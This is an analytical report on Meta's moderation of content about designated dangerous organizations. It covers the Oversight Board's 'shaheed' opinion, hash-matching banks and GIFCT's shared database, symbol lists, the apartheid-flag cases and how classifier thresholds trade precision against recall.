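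In the Öcalan case, the Oversight Board said that the risk from a post depended on the user's intent, the wider context and how other users understood it. Under that test, Meta could leave up a simple condolence but remove a tribute that had become a meeting place for recruits. Moderators would have to read the comments, and Facebook said in the Goebbels case that they did not. Meta would also need to avoid punishing a mourner for what strangers wrote underneath, perhaps by removing the recruiters' comments and leaving the condolence up.

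## The Arabic word "shaheed"

Arabic speakers often call a dead person a shaheed, which English speakers usually translate as "martyr". For years Meta treated the word as praise whenever a user applied it to somebody on its list of dangerous organizations and individuals, whatever else the post contained. The company asked the Oversight Board about this rule in 2023 and relaxed it in 2024.

### What the word means

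The resulting advisory opinion, the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, describes many uses of the word. "Shaheed" can refer to bearing witness or to dying while performing a religious duty. People also use it for soldiers who die for their country and for victims of accidents, political violence or natural disasters. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the people murdered at the Christchurch mosques, so the word can honour victims of terrorism as well as terrorists. Shaheed is also a first name and a surname.

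Many other languages have borrowed the word. In its request to the Board, Meta (2023) noted that reporters in Pakistan use it for listed people whose violent ideology they do not share. Experts had also told the company that in some contexts the word no longer expressed praise.

Meta nevertheless presumed that "shaheed" always meant "martyr", which in English usually implies that the person died for a justified cause. Under the old ban on praise, calling a listed person a martyr counted as giving them a sense of achievement, and Meta's public example was the sentence about Timothy McVeigh. The Arabic version of the policy had the same example, with "shaheed" for "martyr", and this was the only public sign Arabic speakers had that the rule existed. Meta deleted the example in December 2023, when it replaced the ban on praise with a ban on glorification, but it told reviewers to keep removing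 the word.

### A word and a name

For most posts about a listed person, a reviewer has to judge what the user is expressing, but for "shaheed" the reviewer only had to check that the word referred to a listed person. The allowances for news, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. A newspaper could quote a mourner who used the word, but if it used the word in its own voice, Meta removed the article and gave the newspaper a strike. Reporters therefore risked a penalty wherever custom required "shaheed" before a dead man's name.

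The Oversight Board listed several posts that Meta would have removed under this rule:

- A government press release confirming a listed person's death.
- A human rights defender's account of a state summarily executing a listed person.
- A photograph of a protest where placards called a listed person "shaheed".
- A resident's complaint about the condition of a road named after a listed person.

In the last example, the dead man's title is part of the road's name. The resident cannot easily complain about the road without naming it, and is not expressing any opinion of the man by doing so.

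The rule also made mistakes more likely on posts it did not cover. A woman might call her murdered brother "shaheed" and condemn the listed group that killed him. Her post would be permitted, because her brother is not on the list, but it would contain both the word and a listed name. A hurried reviewer, or software trained on earlier removals, could easily mistake it for a violation.

Meta estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It based this estimate on the impressions of its policy experts and reviewers, not on a statistical analysis. It did analyse posts reviewed between November 18, 2021, and January 18, 2022, and found that the word made up the largest category of removals under the dangerous organizations policy, but it did not publish a percentage.

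Others later repeated the estimate with more confidence than Meta had. Axios' *Meta's broad-brush ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (2024) attributed it to the Board and omitted the Board's qualifier "likely". The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) stated it as fact.

Each removal brought a severe strike. Pages reach penalty thresholds sooner than personal profiles, so Meta expected the rule to hamper news outlets and popular pages more often than ordinary users.

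### The options Meta put to the Board

Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020. It consulted 44 outside experts and organizations and devised two alternatives, but could not settle on either. On February 8, 2023, it asked the Board to choose among three options or suggest another.

| Option | When Meta would remove "shaheed" for a listed person | Drawback that Meta identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the ban | Always | It removes harmless speech and may make Meta seem biased against Arabic speakers. |
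| 2. Allow the word for accepted purposes | Unless the post has an accepted purpose, such as news or condemnation, and contains no other praise, support or representation and no signal of violence | Reviewers and software would need more training and might make more errors. |
| 3. Allow the word by default | Only if the post also contains praise, support, representation or a signal of violence | Some posts meant to legitimize attacks could stay up. |

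The second and third options differ mainly in how they treat a user who gives no reason for using the word. Someone who simply commemorated a listed person would lose the post under option 2 but keep it under option 3. Meta expected option 3 to be easier to run than option 2, because reviewers and software could ignore the word and look for violations they could already recognize.

Meta took its six proposed signals of violence from its internal guidance on incitement. The signals were a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry a weapon, military language, references to arson or looting, references to known acts of violence, and calls or support for violence against people.

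The company had no concrete data connecting the word to violence and cited three court cases instead. A man convicted of plotting an attack in Copenhagen had told a relative that he wanted to die as a shaheed. A Texan who pleaded guilty to supporting Islamic State had written much the same in Facebook messages. In Israel, a court convicted the poet Dareen Tatour of incitement over a poem that urged readers to follow "the caravan of martyrs", though she denied calling for violence.

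These cases offer little support for the ban. As Meta described them, none depended on the defendant calling a listed person "shaheed", and the two men were describing their own wish for martyrdom. Their messages are a reason to take such wishes seriously, but they don't justify removing complaints about a road.

### The evidence the Board gathered

The Oversight Board received 101 public comments, 72 of them from the United States and Canada and only 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. It also held five round tables, three of them for regions where the word is common. Participants, including counterterrorism experts, emphasized the lack of evidence that calling listed people "shaheed" causes violence. Others feared that allowing the word would make terrorist groups seem normal and help them recruit.

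The Board was finalizing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. It postponed publication and commissioned another study of how people were using the word. Of the more than 12,000 public posts in the study, only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza without mentioning any listed group or person.

This result is limited because researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, and Meta was removing posts that called listed people "shaheed". The study shows that most people who used the word were talking about people who were not listed. It cannot show what users meant when they applied the word to a listed person, such as a Hamas commander, and the rule covered only those posts.

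The Board therefore asked Meta, which could see the removed posts. Meta replied that the crisis had not changed how people used or understood the word, and that its assessment of which options it could enforce had not changed either. This supports the Board's conclusion, but Meta gave no figures that outsiders could check.

### Necessity and proportionality

On March 26, 2024, the Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban. It applied a test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds states, but the Board uses it to interpret Meta's voluntary human rights commitments. The Board accepted that a private company may sometimes restrict more speech than a government could.

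Preventing terrorist violence was a legitimate aim. But a restriction is necessary only if less intrusive measures would not achieve that aim, and Meta already had several. Its bans on glorification, support, representation and incitement would still apply to a user who called a dead bomber "shaheed" and praised the bombing.

The ban was disproportionate because it removed much harmless speech, most of it by Arabic speakers and by Muslims who speak other languages. The Board repeated its worry about journalists censoring themselves and noted that critics living under a listed group might use respectful language for their own safety. It added that the ban could deepen feelings of exclusion, which the United Nations Development Programme considers a cause of violent extremism.

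A reviewer who removed the complaint about the road was following the rules, so an audit that checked decisions against those rules would have found no error. The reviewer's score would have dropped only for mistakes such as removing the woman's post about her brother. Meta could therefore have reported very accurate enforcement of its rule on "shaheed" while removing thousands of posts that praised nobody.

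A minority of the Board disagreed with this advice. Some members pointed out that terrorist organizations use "shaheed" to glorify killers, which can encourage others to join them, and thought this danger justified the ban. Others noted that nobody had good data on the harm from the word or the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. Some favoured option 2 as a compromise, even though it would be difficult to enforce.

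The lack of data affects both sides of this argument. It is a weaker reason for caution about "shaheed", which many communities use for their dead, than about a word users rarely need. The minority's concern about recruitment is more persuasive for posts that also refer to violence, and the majority's proposal kept the restrictions on those posts.

### The rule the Board proposed

The majority's proposal was close to option 3. Meta would remove a post that called a listed person "shaheed" in only two situations. One was the presence of at least one of three signals of violence:

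- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement that the user intends to carry or use a weapon, or a call for others to do so;
- a reference to an attack or other event on Meta's list.

The other was a separate violation of Meta's policies, such as glorification, or a reference that was unclear for reasons other than the word itself. In either case, the post could still qualify as news reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation.

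The Board left out three of Meta's six signals. It considered two of them, one for military language and one for arson and looting, too broad because Meta had designed them for specific moments of danger such as protests and elections. It left out the third, calls for violence against people, because these already broke another rule. The Board also limited a fourth signal, "known real-world incidents of violence", to events on Meta's list, because it could otherwise have covered almost any war.

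Suppose that Idris, the dead founder of the fictional River Brigade, is in Tier 1 along with his group. The table shows how the two rules, as the author reads them, would probably apply to three posts about him.

| Post | Blanket ban | The Board's rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Shaheed Idris Street has flooded again." | Removal | No violation |
| "Rest in peace, Shaheed Idris," with a picture of him holding a rifle | Removal | Removal as an unclear reference, because the picture shows a weapon |
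| "Shaheed Idris was right to bomb the barracks." | Removal | Removal as glorification, even without a signal of violence |

The mourner could probably keep the second post up by choosing a picture without the rifle. Meta could still remove the tribute as a positive reference with unclear intent, because the Board's rule only stops Meta from counting the word "shaheed" against the post.

A newspaper could use the picture with the rifle to illustrate a report of Idris's death. The Board insisted on keeping the exceptions for such cases, because news media often show dead militants with their weapons. It acknowledged that this made its rule harder to enforce than Meta's option 3.

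A weapon in a picture is a crude sign of what a user means. The family of an armed group's founder, for example, may have few recent photographs of him without one. But reviewers and software can recognize a rifle more consistently than approval, and a weapon has some connection with violence, which the word "shaheed" alone may not have.

The Board did not extend its conclusions to the English word "martyr", because its meaning varies less. It advised Meta to assess similar terms language by language and to apply the usual exceptions to them.

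### What Meta changed

Meta at first accepted only part of the advice. According to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, Meta wanted to find out what would stay up if it used three signals instead of six. It also doubted that reviewers could reliably tell whether a post with a picture of an armed man was neutral discussion. Meta's staff then tested the proposed guidance on real posts from countries where the word was common.

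On July 2, 2024, Meta announced that the three signals, together with its other rules, caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech too much. It did not publish the number of posts in the test or how staff had classified them. Meta now accepted five of the seven recommendations in full and two in part:

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| 1. End the blanket ban | Accepted in full |
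| 2. Publish examples of unclear references | Accepted in full |
| 3. Change reviewers' guidance on "shaheed" | Accepted in full |
| 4. Explain how entities get onto the list and publish totals | Accepted in part, without the totals |
| 5. Audit the list regularly | Accepted in full |
| 6. Explain how it measures accuracy and publish results by language or region | Accepted in part, without the results |
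| 7. Explain how classifiers work and how it sets their thresholds | Accepted in full |

The recommendations about the list matter here because people mostly use "shaheed" for the dead, and Meta keeps dead people on its list. Meta told the Board that it had designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022 and had used its process for removing names fewer than ten times. If Meta kept adding names faster than it removed them, the ban would have covered more and more dead people.

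Meta said it had begun to measure accuracy for individual types of violation within the policy, not only for the policy as a whole. This could help it detect a problem with a single rule, but outsiders cannot compare its performance in Arabic and English without the results.

Meta told the Board in a confidential update that it had changed its guidance for reviewers by October 2024. An appendix to Meta's next public report, which Turner (2025) introduced in *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*, describes the new rule. Reviewers now leave up a post that calls a listed person who has died "shaheed" as part of social or political discourse, including news, neutral discussion and condemnation. They remove the post if it falls outside those contexts and contains one of the three signals.

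In the appendix, Meta promised to put the change into its public policy in 2025. As of October 2026, the policy page did not mention "shaheed" or the three signals. The Board had said it would consider its first recommendation implemented only when the public rules listed the signals. Users who had learned to avoid the word would have to read the appendix to learn that they could use it again.

### The effect on posts

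The Board looked for an effect using Meta's Content Library, a research tool for studying public posts that Meta gave it access to. It found that the daily number of posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The two samples contained 31,498 posts in total, so if they covered both periods completely, the daily number rose from about 72 to about 86.

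The Board presented this increase as evidence that the change had helped free expression. That may be right, but the comparison has no control group, such as posts containing another word for the dead. The second period included the fall of Assad in Syria, when many people would have had reason to write about the dead regardless of Meta's rules. The count also covered every use of "shaheed", although the old ban applied only when the word referred to a listed person. The count left out ordinary users whose posts reach a few hundred people.

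Counting removals before and after October 2024 would be a better test, but only Meta can do that, and its update on the recommendation does not include those counts. When Meta accepted the Oversight Board's advice, the Board said the old rule had led to unfair removals for millions of users, but it did not explain how it reached that figure.

### Objections to loosening the rule

CyberWell, an organization that monitors antisemitism online, had urged the Board to keep the ban and press Meta to enforce it better. For its 2023 submission, its analysts examined 300 Facebook posts that contained "shaheed" and were likely to be antisemitic. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) reports that posts praising listed people were easy to find, even though Meta's rule prohibited them.

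CyberWell found more examples shortly before the Board published its opinion. Some posts praised Saleh al-Arouri, a founding commander of Hamas's military wing, and Ahmed al-Ghandour, who had led its fighters in northern Gaza. A group with about 3,500 followers commemorated dead members of Hezbollah. CyberWell argued that the Board was relying on Meta's other rules to catch such posts, but that Meta did not enforce those rules properly.

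This is a serious objection, because the Board assumed, when it argued for dropping the ban, that Meta would enforce its rules on glorification accurately. But the posts were online while the ban was still in force, so the ban had also failed to remove them. Some would still violate the new rule. CyberWell described a template that combined the words "shaheed" and "mujahid" (a fighter in jihad) with Hezbollah's emblem. The emblem includes a rifle, which a reviewer could treat as a picture of a weapon, and Meta also bans the symbols of Tier 1 groups.

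CyberWell chose posts that were already likely to be antisemitic, so its sample cannot show how often people use "shaheed" to glorify violence. The Board's study after October 7 started from public posts containing the word and found almost no support for Hamas in them. Both findings can be true, because the word is so common that even a small share of its uses can amount to many harmful posts.

CyberWell also complained that Meta's policy did not cover attackers who belonged to no recognized terrorist group. It cited a post celebrating a man who attacked three civilians with a knife at a café in southern Israel in March 2024, killing one. But Meta's published rules do cover lone perpetrators if Meta has listed the attack. It is not public whether Meta had listed this one, so it is hard to tell whether the policy or its enforcement was at fault.

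### Complaints of discrimination and vagueness

Digital rights groups welcomed the Board's opinion. EFF and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had argued in a joint comment that automated removal of words such as "shaheed" violated Arabic speakers' right to non-discrimination. Marwa Fatafta, quoted in Access Now's *A step in the right direction*, said Meta had further stigmatized Arab and Muslim communities by associating the word with terrorism.

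Meta applied the same rule to "martyr" in English, but the rule placed a much heavier burden on Arabic speakers because the two words are used differently. English speakers seldom call the victim of a car accident a martyr, and few of them would need the word to give directions. Meta itself had warned in its request that it might be treating users "inequitably and unfairly".

SMEX wanted Meta to stop using automation to moderate the word "shaheed". Some experts who spoke to the Board preferred to let software send posts containing the word to a human reviewer, as long as it did not remove them for the word alone. Meta could then still use the word as a clue, but it would need many more reviewers who understand the local context.

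SMEX also called Meta's initial reply vague. It thought Meta was using the difficulty of judging pictures of weapons as an excuse to restrict legitimate speech, and it objected that Meta had set no date for publishing examples of unclear references. Meta answered the complaint about legitimate speech in July 2024 by accepting the Board's three signals. The complaint about the date was justified, since Meta still had not published the examples more than two years later.

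Access Now and SMEX asked Meta to disclose any other words it bans under the policy. In its request to the Board, Meta mentioned some examples of praise from its guidance to reviewers, including "hero", "brave" and heart emojis. The Board's advice on "shaheed" does not settle how Meta should treat those expressions, or honorifics for the dead in other languages.

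## Images, symbols and matching against stored copies

A reviewer applying the old rule on "shaheed" at least had to check whom the word referred to, but nobody has to read a post whose picture matches one that Meta has already judged.

### How a matching bank works

When reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, Meta can convert it into a string of data called a hash and store the hash in a matching bank. Software then computes the hash of each new upload and compares it with the stored ones. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta can program a bank to delete matches, cover them with a warning screen or advise a human reviewer. Each bank serves one policy or part of a policy. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search existing posts.

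Identical copies of a file have the same exact hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares and writes 1 for each square lighter than average and 0 for each darker one. A smaller copy gives nearly the same 64 digits, and the software might count two pictures as a match if no more than five digits differ. Allowing more differences would catch more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures that look alike. Meta's software acts on near matches, so it must use more than exact hashes.

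Matching against a bank of stored images finds only copies of what somebody has already judged. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, distinguished between detecting known and new content in its comment on the Colombian case. To find a new propaganda poster, Meta needs a user's report, a reviewer or a classifier.

Suppose the fictional River Brigade publishes a poster of a masked fighter. A supporter uploads it with the caption "Join them", and a newspaper uploads it with an article about the Brigade's recruiting. Both copies have the same hash, which contains nothing about the caption or the account. If Meta deletes every image that matches a hash in its bank, it will remove the newspaper's post, even though it allows news reporting. The problem is smaller for images that Meta bans whatever the caption, such as the footage of victims in the Moscow attack.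 Meta could send matches for other images to a reviewer, but it would lose much of the speed that makes a bank useful.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment on another user's post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police. It showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person who lay bleeding on the ground beside a book and a pencil. Its Spanish motto meant "Baton and Kick".

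Sixteen months later, Meta removed the comment because the cartoon matched an image in a bank of stored images for criminal organizations. The comment had three views and no user reports. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason to its rule against violence and incitement. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta conceded that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment, about a month after removing it.

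Meta said a human reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. But it also told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank under the dangerous organizations policy. If that safeguard was working, two people judged that a cartoon satirizing the police broke the rule on criminal organizations.

Users appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon, and reviewers reversed 210 of them, or 98%. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently among the five who lost. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could match other posts. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta still had not removed the cartoon from the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

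Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed in total but did not allow it to publish the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching system. Outsiders therefore know how many users appealed but not how many lost a post. Some of the removed posts may have been years old, because a bank that searches existing content can remove pictures uploaded long before the mistaken entry.

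In September 2022 the Board asked Meta to re-examine any banked image if users often won appeals against its removal, and to limit the time it takes to remove wrong entries. It also asked Meta to publish how often its banks wrongly contained permitted content, broken down by policy. At the time, Meta mostly checked banks one by one and could not say whether matching was more accurate for dangerous organizations than for hate speech.

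Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a "circuit breaker" that the company expected more of its teams to adopt. It suspends a banked image for another review after a small number of successful appeals, provided they are a reasonable share of all appeals. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of harmless images so that its software leaves copies of them alone. If a recruiting poster were added to an ignore bank by mistake, the software would leave it up each time somebody uploaded it. Meta said it removed images with a high rate of appeals from some established banks within 48 hours, but it did not want a single deadline for all banks because they serve different purposes.

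The circuit breaker would probably have stopped removals of the cartoon after a few of the 210 successful appeals. It will help less with a picture that only ten people post, especially if none of them appeals.

Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the figures could confuse people because a later step may correct a bank's mistake. In the cartoon case, appeals were such a step, but they helped only the users who appealed. Everyone else had to wait until the Board happened to choose the case. Appeal statistics leave those users out, which is a good reason to publish the error rate as well.

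### The database that companies share

A mistake in Meta's own banks affects only Meta's users. But Meta also belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members exchange hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Microsoft, Discord, Pinterest and Zoom among the companies and services that use its database or are connecting to it. X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025.

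When a member finds such material on its platform, it computes a hash. If the material meets the forum's criteria, the member adds the hash to the database with labels but shares no data about the user. The other members can compare the hash with uploads to their own platforms, but they cannot turn it back into a picture.

The forum's criteria have moved from who made the material towards what it does. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 the forum added footage from attackers who recorded or live-streamed their violence, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. Members can now also label material by behaviour, such as recruitment, even if the group behind it is not on any government list.

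At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes, some 123,500 more than a year earlier. They represented about 408,000 distinct items, of which 329,000 were images, 79,000 were videos and 200 were texts. That is roughly six hashes per item, presumably because many versions of the same image or video circulate. About 92% of the hashes had a behavioural label:

| Behavioural label | Share of these labels |
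|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence from terrorist or extremist events | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

About 13% of all hashes had a label for a particular attack. The largest number, almost 120,000, came from the 2022 killing of one person in Udaipur, India, after which the attackers released a video. The Christchurch mosque attacks accounted for about 91,000.

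When companies share hashes, one company's mistake can spread to others. If Meta had added the Colombian cartoon to the shared database, YouTube and Pinterest could have found matches too. GIFCT replies that adding a hash triggers no automatic action by other members, and that a member that finds a match sends the post to human review and then applies its own rules.

This safeguard depends on the second company's reviewers having enough time and knowledge to disagree with the first company. GIFCT lets each member decide how to use the database according to its own rules and resources. As the forum describes the arrangement, a member could program its software to delete every match.

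The glorification label is the most concerning because companies can easily disagree about what counts as glorification. Meta changed its own definition in 2023. GIFCT says its criteria cover only severe material produced by terrorists and violent extremists, on which its members broadly agree. That should exclude most tributes by ordinary mourners. But a journalist's upload on another platform can still match a correctly labelled propaganda video, and a reviewer can't tell from the label why the journalist posted it.

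Members can give feedback on each other's hashes, and the vast majority of it agrees with the labels. But at the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, so this agreement is little evidence that the rest are labeled correctly. Checking old entries may be impossible, because members delete the original pictures and videos after a time to comply with privacy laws. GIFCT lets members decide whether to withdraw a hash once they no longer have the original. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that a working group recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and that GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

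### Meta's three lists of symbols

Every copy of a killer's film of his attack shows the same thing, whereas a symbol appears in many different pictures and may be used by people with opposite views. For example, a neo-Nazi's tattoo and a museum's exhibition poster can both show a swastika.

Meta enforces its ban on the symbols of Tier 1 groups with three lists, as it told the Oversight Board in a case decided in 2025. The lists determine what happens when somebody posts a symbol without a caption or other context:

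| List | What Meta does if there is no context |
|---|---|
| A very short list of notorious symbols that listed entities use routinely and heavily | Removes the post, and adds a strike if the symbol is the main focus of the picture |
| A much longer list of symbols that people mostly use in connection with a listed entity or ideology | Removes the post without a strike |
| A very short list of symbols that also have common harmless uses | Removes the post without a strike, but assesses the symbol only if somebody escalates the post to specialists |

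Glorification, support or representation brings a strike whichever list the symbol is on.

Meta's explanation of how it treats symbols that also have harmless uses is hard to follow. It said that it considers them violations only when the context suggests a listed ideology, but also that it removes them when there is no context.

The lists may also affect people who did not mean to show a symbol. Meta's internal definition of a reference includes "incidental depictions", a phrase that its public policy does not use. If the River Brigade's flag were on the list of notorious symbols, Meta could remove a tourist's uncaptioned photograph of a street because the flag was hanging from a balcony, though the tourist would not get a strike.

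### Two posts with the same rune

The Odal rune is on Meta's list of symbols with common harmless uses. It comes from an alphabet that people in many parts of Europe used until the seventh century. The Nazis adopted the rune, and white supremacists still use it. Two of the Instagram posts that Meta referred to the Oversight Board contained it.

One post was a series of selfies by a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika. Her T-shirt showed an assault rifle and the white supremacist slogan "Defend Europe" in a typeface associated with the Nazis. In the caption, the rune appeared with hearts and symbols that formed a rifle. The Board agreed with Meta that the post glorified white supremacy and should come down. It said each sign might have been permissible alone, but together they left no doubt about the post's meaning.

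The other post showed drawings of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation about blood and fate from the German nationalist writer Ernst Jünger. The caption gave some of the rune's early history and offered prints for sale. The Board agreed with Meta that this post could stay because the text did not refer to Nazism and the sword alone was not enough to make the post a violation.

The seller's purpose is less clear than this result suggests. A caption that doesn't mention the Nazis could come from an artist who likes old alphabets or from a neo-Nazi looking for customers. Meta and the Board gave the seller the benefit of the doubt, although Meta removes ambiguous posts by default.

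The third post in the decision was the "Slavic Army" picture. It showed the Kolovrat, a kind of swastika that is on Meta's longer list. The post dated from 2016 and had fewer than 100 views. The majority upheld its removal partly because the user hoped that their "people will wake up" and would follow "their dreams to the death". The minority saw no direct risk of violence and thought Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead of deleting it.

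Meta had never completed a systematic audit of either of its short lists. The Oversight Board asked it to audit all three lists, explain publicly how it makes them, and build an alert for symbols that cause many wrongful removals. In August 2025 Meta told the Board that it would assess the first two requests. For the third, it pointed to an alert that it had improved after the cartoon case and that already covered symbols in its banks. That alert may detect a wrongly stored picture of an emblem, but it would presumably miss a pattern of reviewers wrongly removing many different photographs that contain the same emblem.

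Meta also agreed to publish its internal definition of references. As of October 2026, Meta had not added it to the policy page.

### South Africa's apartheid-era flag

South Africa used an orange, white and blue flag from 1928 until 1994, a period that included apartheid, its system of legal racial segregation. In 2019 a court there ruled that displaying the flag gratuitously was hate speech, with exceptions for art, scholarship, journalism and other purposes in the public interest. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2023. In *Commission says flag, like OK symbol, constitutes “hate speech”* (2024), the South African Human Rights Commission urged the Oversight Board to take account of this settled legal position.

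The Oversight Board's *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025) concerned two Facebook posts from the months before the country's election in May 2024. One, which had about 600,000 views, showed a white soldier with the flag and asked people to share it if they had "served under this flag". The other combined the flag with pictures of life under apartheid, including a whites-only beach and a Black man on an ice cream bicycle with white children beside him. Its caption called these the "good old days" and told readers to "read between the lines", followed by a winking face emoji and an "OK" hand emoji, which white supremacists sometimes use as a code. This second post had about two million views, and 184 users reported it.

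Meta left both posts up. Reviewers read some of the 184 reports, while Meta handled the rest using software and earlier human decisions. Meta can therefore repeat a mistaken decision to keep a post, much as it can repeat a mistake when a matching bank contains a wrong entry.

All Board members found that both posts broke the dangerous organizations policy, because the flag could not be separated from apartheid, a form of white separatism. The majority considered the posts unclear references to that ideology, while a minority considered them glorification. The majority still upheld Meta's decision to leave them up, holding that removal would be disproportionate because the posts did not call for action or come from an influential speaker, and were unlikely to cause imminent violence or discrimination. Meta could have shown them to fewer people instead. The majority also worried that the ban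 on unclear references was too broad.

The minority would have removed both posts. It argued that many of the comments on them showed that readers had seen a message of white supremacy, and that such messages can discourage the people they target from speaking. It also noted that white nationalists abroad had adopted the flag. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in the United States in 2015, had worn it on his jacket.

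This result is hard to reconcile with the Board's decision on the "Slavic Army" post two months later. A majority first protected posts with over two million combined views, then a majority in the later case upheld the removal of an unclear or glorifying message that fewer than 100 people had seen. The "Slavic Army" caption did mention death, and the Board thought readers might take it as a call to violence. But a post inviting former soldiers to rally around an apartheid flag also has a military theme, and it reached far more people who might respond to it.

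The Board asked Meta to list apartheid as a hateful ideology in its own right and to give reviewers more examples from around the world. Meta had told the Board that it would usually remove the sentence "apartheid was wonderful", but its guidance for reviewers did not include that example. In *Posts Displaying South Africa’s Apartheid-Era Flag* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta promised more examples but agreed only to study how people use the word "apartheid" before deciding whether to list it.

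Meta also promised to resolve a contradiction in its policy, which bans unclear references to hateful ideologies in one place but mentions only "explicit" glorification, support and representation in another. As of October 2026, Meta's policy page still contained both passages and did not list apartheid among the hateful ideologies. A South African who wants to know whether the old flag is allowed has to work out that Meta counts apartheid as white separatism, and then guess which passage a reviewer will apply.

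## Classifiers and language models

Meta relies on classifiers to find violations that match nothing in its banks, and it is now handing much of its reviewers' work to large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Both have to determine what the person posting thinks of the group, which matching against a bank does not require.

### How a classifier scores a post

To build a classifier, engineers gather posts that people have labelled as violating or permitted. The software finds patterns that separate the two sets and adjusts itself until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It can then score a new post, for instance from 0 (almost certainly permitted) to 1 (almost certainly violating). According to Meta, its AI teams build general models that recognize what is in a photo or analyze text, and its integrity teams build on those models to enforce the rules.

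The platform still has to decide what to do with each score. With invented thresholds, it might automatically delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest up. The upper threshold determines how many posts the platform deletes without a human reading them, and the lower one then determines how many posts reviewers have to read.

A classifier also learns the mistakes in its labels, such as the two decisions against the Urdu newspaper if Meta used them for training. Labels that were once correct can also cause errors after the policy changes. A reviewer who removed a compliment about a Taliban road in 2022 applied the ban on praise correctly, but a classifier that still learns from that decision will enforce a definition that Meta has abandoned.

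### Precision and recall

Engineers judge a classifier by its precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rule, and its recall, the share of violating posts that it caught.

The table scales the earlier invented example up to 1,000,000 posts naming listed groups and adds a stricter threshold. Of these posts, 20,000 break the rules. At the looser threshold, the classifier still catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, while at the stricter one it catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%.

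| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 49,000 | 9,800 |
| Violating posts missed | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Precision | 27% | 59% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |

Moving to the stricter threshold saves 39,200 permitted posts but lets through 4,000 more violating ones, or about one for every ten saved. That trade seems worthwhile if the violations are compliments from admirers, but much less so if they are appeals for money or recruits. A platform therefore has reason to set different thresholds for different parts of the policy.

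Human review can recover most of what the stricter threshold misses. Suppose the platform deletes posts above the stricter threshold and sends the 43,200 posts between the two thresholds to reviewers, who judge 95% of them correctly. The reviewers would remove 3,800 more violating posts and 1,960 more permitted ones. Recall would rise to 89%, and precision would be about 60%. But fewer than one in ten of the posts they review would be violations, and people who spend all day looking for something rare may start to miss it. Most wrongful removals would still come from the automatic deletions, which reviewers never see.

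Precision depends on what share of posts break the rule. In a country governed by a listed group, such as Afghanistan, people mention the group constantly for ordinary reasons, and perhaps only 2,000 posts in a million would be violations. At the looser threshold, the same classifier would remove 1,800 violating posts and 49,900 permitted ones, a precision of about 3%. For a small American neo-Nazi group that few people mention except its supporters, 200,000 posts in a million might be violations, and precision would be 82%. If a platform used one threshold for both groups, a far larger share of its removals would be mistaken for Afghans than for Americans, even if the software handled both languages equally well.

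### Detecting a name and detecting approval

Software can find most mentions of a group with a list of its names and their spellings. Finding approval is harder. Consider three posts about the fictional River Brigade:

- "The River Brigade are heroes."
- "My brother thinks the River Brigade are heroes, and it breaks my heart."
- "The River Brigade are heroes, according to the man who sells the coffins."

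All three posts contain the group's name and the same word of praise. A classifier that only counts words would probably give them similar scores. A better one would also use word order and might detect that the second post reports somebody else's opinion. To classify the third correctly, it would have to recognize that the post is a joke at the Brigade's expense.

The evidence of what a user meant is often outside the text. The user who shared the false Goebbels quotation was criticizing Donald Trump, but only the date, the user's location and the friends' comments showed it. A classifier that scores the post alone cannot detect this, however well it processes language.

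Training can make the problem worse. If nearly all the labelled violations name a listed group and few of the permitted posts do, the software can match the labels quite well just by looking for the name. It will then make most of its mistakes on posts by journalists, local residents and others who name the group often. Engineers can counter this by adding many permitted posts that mention the group, but someone must first recognize that those posts are permitted.

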